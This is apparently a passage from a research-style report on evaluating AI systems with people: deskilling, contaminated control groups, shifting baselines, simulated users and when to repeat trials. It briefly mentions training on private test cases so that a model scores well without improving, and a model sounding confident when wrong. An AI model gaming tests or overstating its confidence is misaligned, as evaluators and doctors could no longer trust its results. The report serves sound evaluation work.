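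If the effect is real, it could also distort a trial in which the same doctors work both with and without an AI, because the AI would look better if using it had made the doctors worse without it. Someone who looked only at the period after the software arrived would conclude that it raised detection by about 3 points. But detection with the software was about 3 points lower than it had been before the software arrived. Either of these smaller differences could be due to chance.

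A stronger study would give the software to randomly chosen doctors for several months and then test everyone without it. The same concern exists outside medicine. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers who leave hands-on work to AI could lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice its errors, but it has no data on this.

### What "without AI" means

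Every gain depends on what the comparison group uses. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that programmers already had autocomplete before GitHub Copilot, so even the early studies of Copilot did not compare AI with no assistance. In uplift studies, some comparison groups have only basic internet search, and others can consult human experts.

Participants in the control group may also break the rules by using AI. In a drug trial, these patients usually can't get the drug elsewhere, but anyone with internet access can open a chatbot. If AI raises accuracy by 10 points and 30 percent of the control group secretly uses an equally good one, the measured gain will be only 7 points. Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops, or promise afterwards that anyone who admits to cheating will still be paid. But strict rules can also change who takes part, as with the developers who refused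 to work without AI.

The comparison also changes after the trial, because doctors without the assistant may start using other AI tools. Suppose the hospital's doctors score 75 percent without the assistant and 85 percent with it. Two years later, when everyone has free chatbots on their phones, they score 82 percent without it and 87 percent with it. The assistant has improved, but it now adds 5 points instead of 10. The hospital needs the 5-point figure to decide whether to keep paying for the assistant. A health ministry that wants to know how much AI in general has improved diagnosis needs the 12-point rise from 75 to 87.

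If researchers always compare a new system with the latest alternative, they can overlook a large total change. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. For example, if three successive versions each add 4 points, each study would show an unremarkable gain, although the total improvement would be 12 points.

Paskov and colleagues report that people often confuse how well users perform with an AI now and how well they would perform with it in a few years, after becoming much better at using AI. A trial measures only current performance, but people who decide whether to release or buy a system often need to know about future performance.

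The interviewees suggested several remedies:

- Developers could guarantee access to a frozen version of the model for the length of a study. This keeps the trial clean, but the result may describe a product that nobody can buy by the time it appears.
- Researchers could agree on standard comparison groups for each kind of work, so that results from different studies are easier to compare. They would have to update these standards as ordinary tools improve, and keep some old ones to measure the total change.
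- Organisations could use phased rollouts, in which some people get the AI earlier than others. If the hospital chose the order of its wards at random, the early and late wards would have the same model updates and the same outside chatbots at any given time. The comparison would end when the last ward got the assistant.

### Language models in place of people

Repeating a trial for every update is expensive because researchers must recruit new participants each time. METR expects such trials to become even more expensive as the extra time people need without AI grows. Many evaluators therefore use simulated users, which are language models told to act as a person.

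Some studies of "human-AI teams" include no people. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 sessions in which every team member was the same language model with different instructions. An AI working alone scored 0.71 on data-analysis tasks, and one with two simulated colleagues scored 0.63. This result may help people who organise groups of AI agents, but it is weak evidence about whether human colleagues would make an AI perform worse.

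In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers who needed help from an airline or a shop, and had 31 language models play the same customers in the same 165 tasks. The AI agent helping them succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models as customers, up to 77.8 percent.

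The simulated customers were easier to serve. They tended to give all their details at once, while people left details out and had to be asked for them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was polite in 49 percent of its messages, compared with 15 percent for people, and hardly ever wrote a short message. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Instructions based on these findings made one simulator more humanlike in some ways but less humanlike overall.

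The success rates are questionable because they come from an automatic check of the company's database. People judged that the agent had succeeded in about 71 percent of the conversations that the check counted as failures. Comparing the rates for people and simulated users is still informative because both come from the same check, but neither rate is a good estimate of how many customers would be satisfied.

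The gap between simulated and real users can also differ from task to task. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks so that an agent's success with simulated users averaged 50 percent. Its success with Americans averaged a similar 45 percent, but results on individual tasks differed more. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 31 percent of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39 percent of the time with people. Chance probably explains part of the first mismatch, because the researchers had tried each task only five times with simulated users, and some of the failures would have been bad luck.

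The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39 percent) than with speakers of Standard American English (51 percent). A company that tested only with simulated users would have missed this difference. Replacing one simulated user with another also changed the same agent's success rate, from 67 to 76 percent on the full set of 115 shopping tasks.

Simulated users are better at ranking systems than at predicting what a particular person will prefer. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four AI models without knowing which was which, and had GPT-4o play each of those people in the same experiment. The simulated users reproduced the overall ranking of the models but were poor at predicting which model a particular person would prefer. They were also far less consistent with people's choices than people were with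 their own.

Ranking more systems is harder. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, compared six simulators' rankings of nine AI agents with a ranking based on real users' reactions. The best simulator had a Kendall's tau of 0.67, which, if there were no ties, means it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. It came from *SimulatorArena* (2025), an earlier project that checked, for example, whether a simulated student solved a maths problem when the real student had. As with driving simulators, the most realistic test was not the best predictor. The simulator that behaved most like real users overall had a tau of only 0.44, or 26 of the 36 pairs.

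Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as an instruction to approve broken work. Three existing sets of quality checks each detected only five or six of the faults. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had designed it with such faults in mind. Simulated users could also be too generous without any added fault. One such user asked two agents for a logo and banner, and answered "perfect" both to the agent that delivered the images and to the one that only described how to make them.

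In these studies, systems often rank in roughly the same order with simulated users as with real ones, but the size of a result does not carry over. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients also predicted real people's results poorly. The hospital could use simulated doctors to eliminate the worst of ten assistants, but not to choose between the best two or to estimate the gain. Zhou, Sun and colleagues similarly recommend that real people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and that researchers report whether the ranking stays the same.

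### How long to trust a result

A test result remains useful as long as the likely changes are too small to reverse the decision, so no single expiry date suits every test. Suppose the hospital's trial found a gain of 10 points, and the assistant is worth its price if it adds at least 5. If free chatbots reduce the gain by about one point every two months, the hospital should reconsider after about ten months. If the trial had found a gain of 6 points, the hospital should reconsider after about two months.

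Some events should prompt a check sooner. Most checks can start with something much cheaper than a new trial.

| What changed | Cheap first check | Repeat the trial with doctors if |
|---|---|---|
| The model, its instructions or its safety filters | Run the new version on old cases with known outcomes | It makes more mistakes, or mistakes of a new kind |
| The other AI tools that doctors use | Ask doctors what they use and for which cases | Many use another tool for diagnosis |
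| How often doctors consult the assistant or accept its advice | Review a sample of cases where they accepted it | They are accepting advice that they would once have rejected |
| Doctors' skill without AI | Give them a few old cases to solve unaided | Their scores have clearly fallen |
| The patients or the kind of work | Compare recent cases with those in the trial | Many cases are of a kind that the trial left out |

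The hospital should keep its old cases private, because a developer could otherwise include them in a new model's training data and the model would score well without being any better. A new version can also be just as accurate as the last and still change how doctors behave, for instance by sounding more confident when it is wrong, and testing the AI without doctors would not reveal this. If the supplier can keep two versions running, the hospital could give each update to randomly chosen wards a month before the others and compare their results.
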